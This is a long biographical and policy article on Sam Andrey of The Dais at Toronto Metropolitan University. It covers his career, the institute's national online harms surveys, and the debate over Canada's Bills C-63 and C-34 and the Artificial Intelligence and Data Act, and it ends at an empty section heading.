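# Sam Andrey: policy career, leadership at The Dais, and work on Canadian AI and online harms law

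## From student advocacy and the Ontario government to the university

Sam Andrey is a Canadian policy researcher and the managing director of The Dais, a public policy and leadership think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU), which was called Ryerson University until 2022. In Canadian technology policy, he is known mainly for national surveys on online harms, such as fraud, harassment and hate speech on digital platforms, and for his part in the debate over the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal AI bill that Parliament never passed. Earlier in his career he worked on tuition fees, student loans and schools, first as an advocate for students and later inside the Ontario government.

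Andrey has a BSc from the University of Waterloo and an Executive Certificate in Public Leadership from Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government, according to his Toronto Metropolitan University biography. The Harvard certificate is for working professionals who complete short courses and is not a graduate degree. The Iron Warrior (2009), Waterloo's engineering student newspaper, reported that he studied chemistry and was running for president of the Federation of Students, the undergraduates' union. He lost to Allan Babor by 1,216 votes to 1,168, on a turnout of 15.44 per cent (University of Waterloo, 2009).

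He was already concerned with tuition as a student member of the university's board of governors. *Student Governors Stand Up for Undergraduates*, a post on the campaign blog of his slate, Team Green, says he challenged a tuition increase there in early February 2009. The blog is hardly a neutral source. According to the post, he complained that the universities and the province blamed each other, so nobody answered to students who were struggling to get by. The board approved the increase anyway.

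### The Ontario Undergraduate Student Alliance

By January 2012 Andrey was executive director of the Ontario Undergraduate Student Alliance (OUSA), a lobby group then made up of nine student associations representing more than 145,000 students. Groups like it write policy papers on fees, financial aid and university funding, and lobby ministers, legislators and civil servants to adopt them. OUSA's president is a student leader, while the executive director runs the hired staff.

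The Ontario Undergraduate Student Alliance's *Students support new tuition grant as significant investment in financial assistance* (2012), a press release of January 5, is the clearest record from this period of Andrey speaking in his own name. That day the province had launched a grant worth 30 per cent of average tuition. It was open to full-time Ontario students who had left high school no more than four years earlier and whose parents together earned less than $160,000, and it did not require them to take out a loan. Andrey praised the government for putting students first, then raised OUSA's next request, tuition rules for September that would be "fair, predictable and affordable". The criticism came from OUSA's president, Sean Madden, who regretted that the province was paying for the grant partly by cancelling other student aid.

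The request came as Ontario's rules on university fees were about to expire. Since 2006 they had let universities raise fees by an average of up to five per cent a year. The Ontario Undergraduate Student Alliance's *Tomorrow's Tuition* (2012), a submission to the government dated February, sets out the organisation's proposals for replacing them. The submission lists Andrey as executive director, alongside the president and three other staff, but names no author, so its contents are best read as the positions of an organisation he ran.

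OUSA wanted the province to hold fee increases to inflation and raise its grants to universities. It had long held that students should cover a third of operating costs, and by its count they were covering about 47 per cent. Its case for the cap relied on the contested claim that higher fees keep people out of university. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario, a provincial agency, had reported that Canadian research showed no consistent relationship between fees and participation. OUSA replied that such studies did not separate growth in total enrolment from the enrolment of under-represented groups, and that they examined only small fee changes. It pointed to the University of Western Ontario's medical school, where the share of students from households with incomes of $40,000 fell by more than half in the first four years after the province deregulated fees.

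That example is weaker support than it looks, because professional fees rose by an average of 132 per cent between 1996 and 2002, while the 2012 dispute was over whether tuition should rise by five per cent a year or by the rate of inflation. That is a small change of the sort that OUSA faulted the other studies for examining, although five per cent a year compounds, and average tuition had risen by 35 per cent under the expiring rules. OUSA also warned that continued increases would leave even grant recipients paying more than before in "just a few years". If the comparison is with the full fee before the grant, a student who pays 70 per cent of a fee growing at five per cent a year would not pay more than that until the eighth year.

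The submission makes a stronger case on how universities bill students. Nine Ontario universities charged a flat fee to anyone above a certain course load. At the University of Toronto the threshold was 60 per cent of a full load, so a student taking three courses paid $5,400 instead of the $3,200 they would have cost if charged individually. Sixty per cent was also the minimum load for aid from the Ontario Student Assistance Program (OSAP), the province's system of student loans and grants, so a student who dropped below it to avoid the flat fee lost the aid. The Ontario Undergraduate Student Alliance asked the province to require equal charges per credit and to enforce the rule by deducting any fees a university collected in breach of it from that university's operating grant.

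OUSA also proposed changes to how the new grant fitted into OSAP. Officials calculated a student's need by subtracting the student's resources from their estimated costs. Aid covered that need up to a ceiling, which was $12,240 over two terms for a single student, and the province converted any loan above $7,300 into a grant. Many students had needs above the ceiling. Under the government's plan, students who already received more than the new grant's value in older grants or debt relief would get nothing extra, so the poorest would gain nothing from the largest grant program in Ontario's history. OUSA proposed raising the ceiling by the value of the grant, about $1,600, to $13,840. It also wanted to fold the older Ontario Access Grants into the new one, open it to students who refused to borrow, and deduct the money directly from tuition bills.

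Andrey left soon afterwards. *Affording Our Future*, another OUSA paper from later that year, listed Rylan Kinnon as executive director (Martin and Pin, 2012).

### Student aid and the minister's office

Andrey then joined the permanent public service as policy manager for OSAP, the program he had been lobbying about. Managers at that level typically supervise the analysts who work out what a change in eligibility rules would cost and whom it would reach, and who draft options for ministers. Ministers choose among those options, and the managers' names rarely appear on the resulting policy.

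This makes his role in student aid reform hard to determine. George Brown College's *Sam Andrey*, a short teacher biography, says he "worked to reform the student financial assistance system" but gives no details. He may have worked on the Ontario Student Grant, created in Ontario's 2016 budget, but his biographies neither date his time at OSAP nor connect him with the grant. According to the University of Waterloo's *Ontario Budget 2016* (2016), it was to provide non-repayable money up front and free tuition for students from families earning $50,000 or less. The design has much in common with what OUSA had asked for in 2012, but this is poor evidence of who drew it up, because student groups, officials and politicians had all worked on the question for years. The next government cancelled the free tuition program and announced that all aid would include a loan component of at least 10 per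 cent, according to the College Student Alliance's *Government Announces New Policies OSAP Tuition Ancillary Fees* (2019).

He moved from student aid to schools, as director of policy and then chief of staff to Ontario's minister of education. Both were political posts outside the permanent civil service. A minister's director of policy leads a small group of advisers who check the ministry's proposals against the government's commitments and prepare the minister for cabinet. The chief of staff runs the minister's office, managing the minister's time, the advisers, and relations with the premier's office and the senior civil servants who run the ministry. Such staff normally serve at the minister's pleasure and lose their jobs when the government leaves office.

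It is not entirely clear which minister Andrey served. Ontario publishes the names and titles of its better-paid public employees every year. Ontario Sunshine List, a site that republishes the data, lists him as chief of staff at Education for 2017 and 2018, but the disclosure doesn't name the minister. Mitzie Hunter was education minister from June 2016 until January 17, 2018, and Indira Naidoo-Harris held the post from then until the Liberal government left office on June 29, 2018. Sunshine List Stats' *Samuel Andrey*, drawn from the same disclosure, also shows a second chief of staff at Education in 2018, Giuseppina Verrilli. Andrey may have left when Hunter did or stayed on under Naidoo-Harris. The 2017 entry makes it more likely that he served under Hunter for most of his time as chief of staff.

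He took few positions under his own name in these years, as one would expect in either job. George Brown College describes his work as advancing achievement, equity and well-being in education and child care.

### The Leadership Lab and the survey of Toronto's digital divide

Andrey moved into technology policy through the Leadership Lab, a centre at the university for civic leadership and policy research, which he joined as director of policy and research. Karim Bardeesy had co-founded the lab in 2017. According to The Dais's staff biographies, Bardeesy is a former deputy principal secretary to Premier Kathleen Wynne, in whose Liberal government Andrey had also worked. Their shared political background is useful context for the advice they later gave to governments.

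The Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship's *Sam Andrey*, a page dated January 20, 2021, gives his title as director of policy and research at the Ryerson Leadership Lab. He did not join the Brookfield Institute, a separate think tank on the innovation economy at the same university. His affiliation is easy to mistake because of that page and because the two centres merged in 2023 to form The Dais.

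Alongside his research, he has taught public policy, leadership and advocacy at TMU and at George Brown College, also in Toronto. He sits on the board of the Institute of Public Administration of Canada, a national association for public servants and the academics who study their work, and chairs its committee on research and professional practices.

The Brookfield listing probably stems from a joint project published the same month. *Mapping Toronto's Digital Divide* (Andrey, Masoodi and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,500 residents aged 16 and older, conducted between November 25 and December 3, 2020, when the pandemic had pushed school, work and much of health care online. Andrey and Joe Masoodi were from the Leadership Lab, and their co-author Nisa Malli was from Brookfield. The city paid part of the cost.

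Online panels cannot reach people who are offline, so the team split the sample for its survey of internet access. Two thousand people answered online, with quotas for age, income and part of the city. Another 500 answered an automated telephone survey aimed at the 34 of Toronto's 95 postal areas with the most low-income households or older residents. The researchers then weighted the answers by income to match the census. Both groups came from panels that people had opted into, so the report's margin of error, two percentage points, is what a random sample of that size would have had.

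Ninety-eight per cent of households had internet at home. Only 43 respondents lacked it, too few to say much about them, though about half gave cost as a reason. The larger divides were among people already online. Thirty-four per cent of households worried about paying their internet bill over the next few months, including 51 per cent of those with incomes under $30,000 and 62 per cent of single-parent households. Latin American, South Asian and Black respondents worried more than white or East Asian respondents. Two programs offered home internet for $10 a month to some low-income households, but only three per cent of respondents with incomes under $30,000 paid that little.

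In the survey, 38 per cent of households reported download speeds below 50 megabits per second, the national target of Canada's telecommunications regulator. That figure probably overstates the share of households whose subscriptions fell short, because the target refers to a subscription's maximum speed. The online questionnaire included a link to a speed test, and Andrey and colleagues acknowledged that this made people more likely to report their speed at that moment, which is often lower. Of the households below the target, 58 per cent called their speed adequate for their needs and another 25 per cent called it fast. The speed test is less likely to explain the gap between income groups, since everyone was asked the same question. Some 69 per cent of households with incomes above $70,000 reported speeds over 50 megabits per second, compared with 48 per cent of those with incomes under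 $30,000. The correlation between what households paid and the speed they reported was only 0.22.

Toronto was considering building its own broadband network at the time, and the Ryersonian's *Toronto looking to build its own high-speed internet network for low-income communities* quoted Masoodi as a co-author of "the Brookfield report". The city's executive committee backed the plan unanimously. It is unclear how much the survey influenced the vote, but the city later funded more work, including *Towards a Digital Equity Policy* (Abdelaal and Andrey, 2022), written for the Leadership Lab. *Toronto's Digital Divide* (Lockhart and Andrey, 2024) returned to the subject under the name of The Dais.

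## The Dais and his role in running it

Andrey was managing director of The Dais when it published its follow-up on Toronto's digital divide in 2024. He no longer holds that post, although some profiles still give him the title. André Côté (2026), the institute's executive director, wrote in its early-summer newsletter that Mark Hazelden was taking on a new role as managing director.

### Two institutes become one

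The Brookfield Institute opened in 2015 with a $16 million donation from Jack Cockwell and the Brookfield Partners Foundation, according to The Dais. Cockwell is a former head of the investment company now called Brookfield. Under founding executive director Sean Mullin, the institute's researchers studied subjects such as digital skills, technology workers and fast-growing companies.

The Leadership Lab followed in 2017, with more emphasis on training people for public life. In *So long, and thanks for everything*, a farewell letter to colleagues and partners, Bardeesy (2025) thanked the university's president, Mohamed Lachemi, for investing in the idea. He also said that Andrey and Shoaib Ahmed, whom he had met through Lachemi, "helped launch and grow" the lab. Bardeesy did not say who did what, but Andrey was still on the education ministry's payroll for part of 2018, so he probably arrived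 after the lab had opened and may have done more to grow it than to launch it.

Toronto Metropolitan University announced on January 12, 2023, that it would merge the Leadership Lab and the Brookfield Institute. According to the university's *Leadership Lab and Brookfield Institute to merge* (2023), Bardeesy would run both as executive director until the new organisation had a name, and Mullin was leaving after eight years. The new organisation would provisionally work on the innovation economy, lifelong learning, and democracy.

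The Dais launched in the last week of April before a crowd of more than 400, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *New public policy and leadership institute officially launches at TMU* (2023). The launch took place at Wonk Prom, the afterparty to the annual dinner of the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank. By then the institute's three areas had become innovation and technology, education and skills, and democracy and trust. Andrey's work on online platforms spans the first and last.

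The Brookfield Institute and the Leadership Lab formed The Dais by "merging as one", according to the Brookfield Institute's notice. Bardeesy and Andrey, who took the two senior management posts, both came from the Leadership Lab, so the common description of The Dais as a renamed Brookfield Institute is misleading about who ended up in charge. Viet Vu, who leads the economic research, and Hazelden, who ran partnerships before he became managing director, came from the Brookfield Institute. Hazelden was a co-founding member of the institute, according to the National Institute on Ageing's staff profile, *Mark Hazelden*.

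### What the managing director did

The executive director leads the institute and answers to the university. At the time of the merger, Bardeesy reported to Glenn Craney, the university's chief strategy officer. He also represented the institute publicly, speaking at its launch and explaining its purpose to partners. Andrey's job was more internal. In April 2024 The Dais said he was responsible for coordinating its policy, leadership development and operations teams.

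The policy staff produced research reports and recommendations. The leadership development staff ran fellowships, masterclasses and short courses, which The Dais's *Media and Brand Toolkit* presents as a way to equip people to change policy in their own organisations and communities. Operations staff handled hiring, payments and financial reporting. The institute had a little over 20 staff in Toronto, according to its page for a 2024 program, so it was small enough for one person to keep track of most of its work.

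A single project at an organisation like The Dais usually needs several teams. For a national survey, researchers write the questionnaire and analyse the answers, while others contract the polling company, keep the work within the funder's budget, prepare the release and perhaps organise an event where officials can discuss the findings. A managing director typically coordinates this work by settling who does what and by when, and decides which project takes priority when two need the same people.

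Other managers worked between Andrey and the individual studies. Côté was director of policy and research and head of the institute's program on secure and responsible technology, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *André Côté*. Vu managed economic research, and Camara Chambers, a former executive director of Volunteer Toronto, directed leadership development. Andrey therefore had some responsibility for the institute's policy work as a whole, but that does not make him an author of all of it. A labour market report by Vu's economists, for example, is poor evidence of Andrey's views on the subject. His own views are clearest in the papers and submissions that carry his name, which he continued to write as managing director.

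It is unclear exactly when Andrey became managing director. Ontario's Sunshine List gives his title for 2022 and 2023 as director of policy and research, the post he had held at the Leadership Lab, and for 2024 as "Senior Director The Dais". The Dais was already calling him managing director by April 2024, so senior director was probably the payroll name for the same position. He must have taken it up during the institute's first year.

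### The people he worked with

Andrey worked with Bardeesy longer than with any other colleague. Before entering politics, Bardeesy was an editorial writer and business reporter at *The Globe and Mail* and a columnist on politics and policy at the *Toronto Star*. He then served as executive director of policy for Ontario's Liberal premiers Dalton McGuinty and Kathleen Wynne. Andrey had done similar work in a single ministry, so both men knew how a proposal gets from a policy paper to cabinet. At the university, Bardeesy co-taught Making the Future, a course that won him two teaching awards.

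Côté had worked with the Leadership Lab before The Dais existed. He was a consultant at various times and, with the lab and other partners, developed Dive: Student Aid, a digital tool for teaching through case studies, according to his staff biography at The Dais, *André Côté*. Andrey knew the subject well from managing policy for Ontario's student aid program, though it is unclear whether he worked on the project. Côté had approached student aid from the political side, as senior adviser to Ontario's deputy premier, who was also the minister of advanced education. He had also been chief operating and strategy officer of NEXT Canada, a non-profit that supports entrepreneurs and start-ups.

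Angus Lockhart, a senior policy analyst, was one of two colleagues junior to Andrey who were important to the work that made him known in technology policy. Lockhart co-wrote the 2024 Toronto report with Andrey and worked with him on the surveys of online harms. He came from market research and public affairs, where he had studied how Canadians' opinions relate to their behaviour, which is useful training for interpreting survey responses. At The Dais he also studied how companies and governments adopt new technology.

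Christelle Tessono, a policy and research assistant, worked with Andrey on the critique of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. She had spent two years as an emerging scholar at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy and, before joining The Dais, had worked on facial recognition, gig work and political advertising on social media. She had also supported the legislative work of two MPs through a non-partisan internship program.

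Joe Masoodi, Andrey's co-author on the first Toronto survey, had done research at the Surveillance Studies Centre at Queen's University. Colleagues like Masoodi and Tessono brought knowledge of surveillance and digital rights that Andrey had not gained in his earlier jobs in education and government.

### Funding and party ties

The Dais gets about one-seventh of its funding from the university and has to raise almost all the rest elsewhere. Under its published rules, it accepts money only from organisations that leave it full editorial control and allow it to remain non-partisan. It refuses money from political parties, groups with explicit party affiliations, and funders who would restrict its research or recommendations or whose association could damage its reputation. It also promises to name each project's funders on everything it publishes about that project.

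The rules protect well against direct interference by funders, but less well against subtler pressure. Researchers with full control over a report still need someone to fund the next one, so an institute may drift towards the questions that funders want answered. The rule on commercial interests is also fairly loose. The Dais will not take money for work that would "solely serve the commercial interests of a particular funder", but it could still accept money for work that partly serves them.

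Disclosure is probably the more useful safeguard, since it lets readers judge for themselves. The city helped pay for the 2021 Toronto survey, which was relevant to its own broadband plan. Readers would want to know that, though it is no reason to distrust the figures.

Non-partisanship is harder to assess, because several of the people who ran the institute had worked for Ontario's Liberal governments. Bardeesy and Andrey had both been political staff under Wynne, and Côté had advised her deputy premier. Hazelden had spent a decade in senior political roles in the provincial government, including as director of economic policy for the premier. Bardeesy also ran for the Liberals in the Toronto riding of Parkdale–High Park in the June 2022 Ontario election and lost. Seven months later, the university chose him to lead the merged institute.

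He ran again, this time federally, and won the seat of Taiaiako'n–Parkdale–High Park on April 28, 2025 (The Dais, 2025). Prime Minister Mark Carney then made him one of two parliamentary secretaries to the minister of industry. Parliamentary secretaries are MPs who assist a minister but do not run the department.

Bardeesy's new post was connected with AI law, on which Andrey had been a critic, but less directly than it would have been a few years earlier. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry minister's department, would have overseen the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act if Parliament had passed it. But by 2025 the government had a separate minister for artificial intelligence, and Carney made Taleeb Noormohamed that minister's parliamentary secretary.

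The institute's funding rules bar money from political parties, but they do not restrict where its staff have worked or whether its director may run for office. Still, a shared political past is weak evidence of bias in the research. Andrey's best-documented position on AI law is a critique of a bill that a Liberal government introduced, which suggests he was not writing to please the party.

The institute's events support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In February 2025 it hosted forums with the leaders of two provincial parties, Bonnie Crombie of the Liberals and Marit Stiles of the New Democrats, according to *Vol. 58, Issue 10* of The Eyeopener, the university's student newspaper. The institute was willing to host a rival of the Liberals, but both parties were then in opposition to Ontario's Progressive Conservative government, so the forums reveal little about its relations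 with the right.

### The change of leadership in 2025

Côté was already interim executive director when Bardeesy won his seat, presumably because Bardeesy had stepped aside to campaign. Bardeesy left the university in early May. Côté's appointment seems to have become permanent in the following months, since he signed *Happy Holidais*, a year-end message to the institute's supporters, as executive director without the word "interim" (Côté, 2025). The institute's media toolkit was out of date in March 2026 and still listed him as interim.

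Other senior people were on leave during this period, but nothing connects Andrey with the leaves. In his farewell letter, Bardeesy mentioned that some directors were on year-long leaves "as they pursue other professional and personal opportunities", but he didn't name them. When Côté welcomed the returning directors back in 2026, he named only Chambers and Hazelden, who could be all the directors Bardeesy meant.

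Hazelden's job as managing director also differs from Andrey's. Côté described it as leading operations, looking after strategic partnerships, supporting the team and advancing the institute's mission across the university and beyond. Hazelden had worked on partnerships for years, while the description of Andrey's role listed policy first among the teams he coordinated. The institute seems to have reshaped the job to suit the person who holds it.

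It is unclear when Andrey left the post or where he works now. The latest dated record of him in a job at The Dais is the salary disclosure for 2024. Toronto Metropolitan University's experts' site still listed him as managing director in November 2025, but that profile is undated and may have been old. The media toolkit is inconclusive evidence that he had already left. Its short list of experts for journalists, which appears to date from Côté's interim period, omits Andrey but includes Chambers, with a note that she was on leave. However, the list also omits Hazelden, who later came back.

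By the summer of 2026, other people were speaking for the institute on Andrey's subjects. When the federal government brought back its online harms legislation, Lockhart discussed it with the television station CityNews.

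## The national surveys of online harms and the case for a platform law

The bill Lockhart discussed on CityNews, Bill C-34 (the Safe Social Media Act), would regulate social media platforms and AI chatbots. The Dais had argued for such a law for years, relying heavily on its own national poll, the Survey of Online Harms in Canada. Andrey had led the survey since 2019, according to his biography in the 2024 edition.

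The Dais counts six editions of the survey, four of them from before its founding. The researchers polled 3,000 residents in August 2019, 2,000 in May 2020, 2,500 in March 2021 and 2,022 in October 2022, then about 2,500 each in April 2024 and January 2025. The institute calls the survey annual, but there was no polling in 2023, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

### What the 2024 survey found

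*Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2024* (Lockhart, Laghaei and Andrey, 2024) is the latest edition that clearly carries Andrey's name. It reports the answers of 2,501 residents aged 16 and older. Pollara ran the survey online, in English and French, from April 11 to 22, using a panel maintained by another pollster, Leger. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, language and region to match the census. As with the Toronto survey, the margin of error of two percentage points is only notional. The federal government partly funded the survey.

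Three-quarters of respondents said that at least a few times a year they saw news they immediately suspected was false, and 68 per cent saw news they believed and later learned was false. Some 63 per cent had seen hate speech, 60 per cent deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of people doing things they never did), 58 per cent identity fraud or impersonation, and 49 per cent the promotion of physical violence.

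These figures measure what people think they saw, so they include accurate stories that people wrongly dismissed as false and miss deepfake videos that people didn't recognise. Lockhart and colleagues asked for recent examples, which helps with this problem, and found that some people were confusing deepfakes with genuine photographs edited by hand.

Far fewer people said they had been targets themselves. Ten per cent said they had been targeted with hate speech, eight per cent with harassment that made them fear for their safety, and four per cent said someone had shared their intimate images without consent. The hate speech question is ambiguous because it asked whether people had "been targeted with" speech promoting hatred against a group they identify with. Someone who had only seen a hateful post about their group could reasonably say yes.

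The rate was 27 per cent among 2SLGBTQ+ respondents and 19 per cent among people with disabilities. It was 28 per cent among Middle Eastern respondents and 43 per cent among Jewish respondents, but those groups had only 33 and 22 respondents, so each figure represents about nine people. A warning about the small samples appears in the body of the report, but the summary gives the Middle Eastern figure without it.

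Respondents also rated from 1 to 9 how much they trusted companies to act in the public interest. Fifty-five per cent gave TikTok a 3 or lower, and eight per cent gave it a 7 or higher. Forty-eight per cent gave the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, a 7 or higher.

To measure belief in false claims, the researchers showed people eight statements, seven of them false. The false statements included claims that the Holocaust has been exaggerated and that the "15-minute city", a planning idea that puts daily needs close to home, is a scheme to track people and limit their movement. Fifty-four per cent of respondents judged at least six statements correctly, and 11 per cent judged fewer than three correctly. The researchers counted "don't know" as a failure to identify the claim, so the "high misinformation" group can include people who have never heard of a conspiracy theory as well as people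 who believe it. On the 15-minute city claim, 45 per cent were unsure and 20 per cent believed it.

People who got news from social media mostly scored lower. Those who used news websites averaged 6.07 correct answers, compared with 5.00 for Facebook users and 4.72 for TikTok users. In early 2026, The Dais's *Canadians want social media regulation. Parliament needs to get on with it* cited a link between social media use and belief in false information as a sign that the platforms threaten democracy.

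That claim goes further than the survey can support. Respondents under 30 scored lower than older people and were also the heaviest users of TikTok, so age may explain part of the gap. People who used none of the listed news sources scored lowest, at 3.76, while Reddit users averaged 5.93, close to the top. Perhaps people who follow the news closely know more and choose different sources. The 2025 edition states that its data cannot separate cause from effect for ChatGPT users, and the same limitation applies to every platform on the list.

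### How firm is the support for regulation?

The researchers asked people to choose between three pairs of statements. Sixty-eight per cent said reducing hate speech, harassment and false information mattered more than free expression, and the same share wanted government to intervene. Sixty-four per cent wanted government to address the intentional spread of false information. Only 46 per cent chose regulation in all three pairs, and 15 per cent rejected it in all three.

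The question's wording probably raised support for intervention. Respondents had to choose between saying that government should require platforms "to act responsibly" and reduce harmful content, and saying that it should have no role. Even those who were unsure or wanted government to have a limited role had to pick one.

Specific measures were even more popular. Lockhart and colleagues tested 12 possible requirements, showing each person eight of them, and every one had at least 80 per cent support and no more than five per cent opposition. A requirement to remove child sexual abuse material and report it to police had 92 per cent support.

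Support for an actual bill was much lower. The government had introduced Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, two months earlier, and only nine per cent of the 1,273 people asked about it were clearly familiar with it. The 471 who were at least vaguely familiar with the bill included 61 per cent who supported it, or less than a quarter of everyone asked.

Public support for a measure is also poor evidence that it works. In the 2024 survey, 64 per cent of respondents strongly supported making platforms label deepfakes. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) evaluated labels on AI-generated posts and concluded that the platforms' current approach was not working. Small labels were ineffective. Full-screen warnings did best, but no major platform used them.

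Opinion also becomes less settled when people have to consider how a rule would work. For *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies*, Chan, Wood-MacLean and colleagues (2026) polled 1,306 Canadians in May 2026. Sixty-nine per cent thought a social media ban would make children safer online. Opinion was more divided on age verification, which such a ban needs, and one in five people were unsure. Taylor Owen of McGill University, a co-author, is a prominent supporter of platform regulation, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain the result.

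### The 2025 update

It is unclear whether Andrey worked on the latest edition. The Dais's *2025 Survey of Online Harms Finds that Canadians Want Action* (2025), a newsletter announcing the results, credits Lockhart and does not mention Andrey.

The Dais's *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (2025) puts the polling in February, but Pollara's *The Dais (TMU) releases Sixth National Survey on Online Harms* (2025) gives the dates as January 20 to 27, with a sample of 2,502 residents aged 16 and older. Pollara is probably right, since it conducted the survey and gives exact dates. January also fits the answers, because respondents cited false stories about that month's wildfires in Los Angeles.

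The table compares the last three editions, using percentages from Lockhart and colleagues and The Dais.

| Respondents who... | October 2022 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| saw deepfakes at least a few times a year | not asked | 60 | 67 |
| saw identity fraud or impersonation at least a few times a year | 59 | 58 | 63 |
| saw promotion of violence at least a few times a week | 15 | 16 | 18 |
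| were targets of hate speech | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| had low trust in X, formerly Twitter | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| believed a group was trying to replace native-born Canadians with immigrants | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| wanted government to make platforms act responsibly | 67 | 68 | 69 |

Even with random samples of this size, a difference between two editions would generally have to be about three percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The increase in deepfakes is much larger. Andrey and his co-authors had reported a slight decline in exposure to hate speech since 2019, but the share of respondents who saw it at least a few times a week rose from 22 per cent in 2022 to 27 per cent in 2025.

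Support for intervention barely changed, and the 2025 report describes these attitudes as steady. The institute nevertheless titled its commentary on the results *Calls for Government Action Grow as Online Harms Rise*. The survey found a large, stable majority in favour of intervention, which is a good enough argument for a law without the claim that support is growing.

### From Bill C-63 to Bill C-34

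In the 2024 report, Andrey and his co-authors called Canada "relatively slow to regulate" platforms compared with many similar countries. Bill C-63, the proposed *Online Harms Act*, was the government's attempt to catch up. It centred on a duty of care, which it called a duty to act responsibly. Platforms would have had to assess the risk of users encountering harmful content, take steps to reduce it, and explain those steps in a digital safety plan. An independent regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would have checked the plans and enforced the duty. Global News reported that the Parliamentary Budget Officer expected the bill's regulators to cost about $200 million over five years.

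The bill covered seven kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, material that bullies children, material that encourages them to harm themselves, hatred, incitement to violence, and violent extremism or terrorism. Platforms would have had to quickly take down individual posts only of the first two kinds. For the rest, the duty would have applied to how the service worked, including its reporting tools and how it recommended posts.

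The survey supports this design less directly than the institute's commentaries imply. Many of the measures it tested require platforms to remove particular posts or accounts, including hate speech, which C-63 left to the safety plans. The bill's list does not include identity fraud or false news, which was the harm respondents reported most often.

C-63 died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government prorogued Parliament in January 2025. That April, The Dais and more than 45 civil society groups published an open letter asking the federal party leaders to commit to online safety legislation. In early 2026, the institute argued that the core of C-63 had "worked" and that a new bill should keep the duty of care and the independent regulator. It also wanted the bill to cover chatbots, and would accept a minimum age only as part of a wider law.

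The government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. It keeps the seven categories, according to *Canada's Digital Safety Act* (2026) by the law firm Blakes, and again relies on safety plans and a Digital Safety Commission. It adds duties for major AI chatbots and bars people under 16 from holding social media accounts, although a platform can get an exemption once the commission approves its plan. A company that defies a commission order could face a fine of up to $20 million or five per cent of its global revenue, whichever is greater (Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026)).

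The Dais's *The Safe Social Media Act Is Here. Canada Must Get This Done* urged Parliament to study the bill and pass it quickly. Neither of the institute's 2026 commentaries names Andrey, so they are poor evidence of his own views on the age limit or on chatbots. Côté represented The Dais when a House of Commons committee studied the effects of social media on children.

By December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so the minister responsible, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed.

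### Should online harms law cover chatbots?

Before C-34 appeared, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the Online Harms Act "the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots" (Geist, 2026). The AI minister, Evan Solomon, was reportedly considering pressing companies such as OpenAI to tell police about more of the dangers they found in private chats, and attention had turned to the act as a way to regulate these companies. The act was a poor fit for chatbots because C-63 dealt with material that users share with one another and left out private messages, whereas a chatbot conversation is private and the company's own system writes half of it. A company that has to look for dangerous users also has to monitor what every user says.

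McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which had worked with The Dais on online safety, made the opposing case. Its paper *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cited two recent failures. OpenAI's systems flagged the future Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, months before an attack that killed eight people. The company banned the account but did not contact police. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualized images of women and children without their consent.

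Grok is the better example for the centre's argument because intimate images shared without consent were already on C-63's list and spread through a social platform, X. The Tumbler Ridge case raises the separate question of when a company should report a private conversation to police, which a general duty of care does not answer. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) gives a narrower reason for including chatbots, which is that they can reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely in sensitive situations. Companies can address much of that through product design without sending more conversations to police, so Geist's objection is weaker against this part of the bill than against mandatory reporting.

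### Free expression and age checks

The dispute over speech is mostly about hatred. C-34 uses a civil law standard, which covers content that foments "vilification and detestation", while the Conservatives want the stricter wording of the criminal law. The government replies that the bill sends nobody to jail. The bill requires platforms to address hate speech in their safety plans, but not to remove it. Critics reply that a company facing large fines will remove lawful posts to be safe. Owen asked the committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" He said platforms could stop promoting a post without silencing its author.

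Owen's argument works for recommendations but does not address the risk that a nervous company will delete posts. The Dais's response is weaker, since it warned Parliament against "disingenuous critiques about stifling speech" without answering them. The survey results do not help much either, because the Charter protects speech even if 68 per cent of people would rather have less hate online. The digital rights group OpenMedia gave a more useful answer. According to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* (2026), the group asked the committee to build protection for rights into the safety plans and to strengthen the commission's independence.

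OpenMedia is also hard to dismiss as a defender of the industry, because its *Fix Bill C-34* campaign supports the duty of care. The campaign opposes the ban on accounts for under-16s, mainly because enforcing it means checking everyone's age. MediaPolicy.ca expects that platforms could clear most adults by looking at their past activity, but that people close to 16 would have to provide photo identification or a face scan. OpenMedia's *Digital Safety Survey* (2026), which drew more than 2,500 responses, also found support for stronger privacy protection. OpenMedia sent the survey to its own community, so the result cannot be compared with The Dais's national figures.

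The timing makes the privacy problem worse. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, pointed out that the ban could begin before the commission exists, and that the bill sets no criteria or timeline for exemptions. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Millions of people might verify their age to use a platform that is later exempted. Liberal MPs have defended the bill as an "earned exemption model" that rewards platforms for becoming safer, but platforms cannot earn exemptions until the regulator is able to assess them.

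Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, proposed delaying the age ban until the commission can review safety plans. Her proposal would keep the duty of care, which The Dais and OpenMedia both support, and spare many users an age check. The survey's youngest respondents are 16, so it offers little guidance on the trade-off for the people the ban would affect. Miller told the committee he was open to amendments but did not say whether he would accept this one.

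## The critique of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

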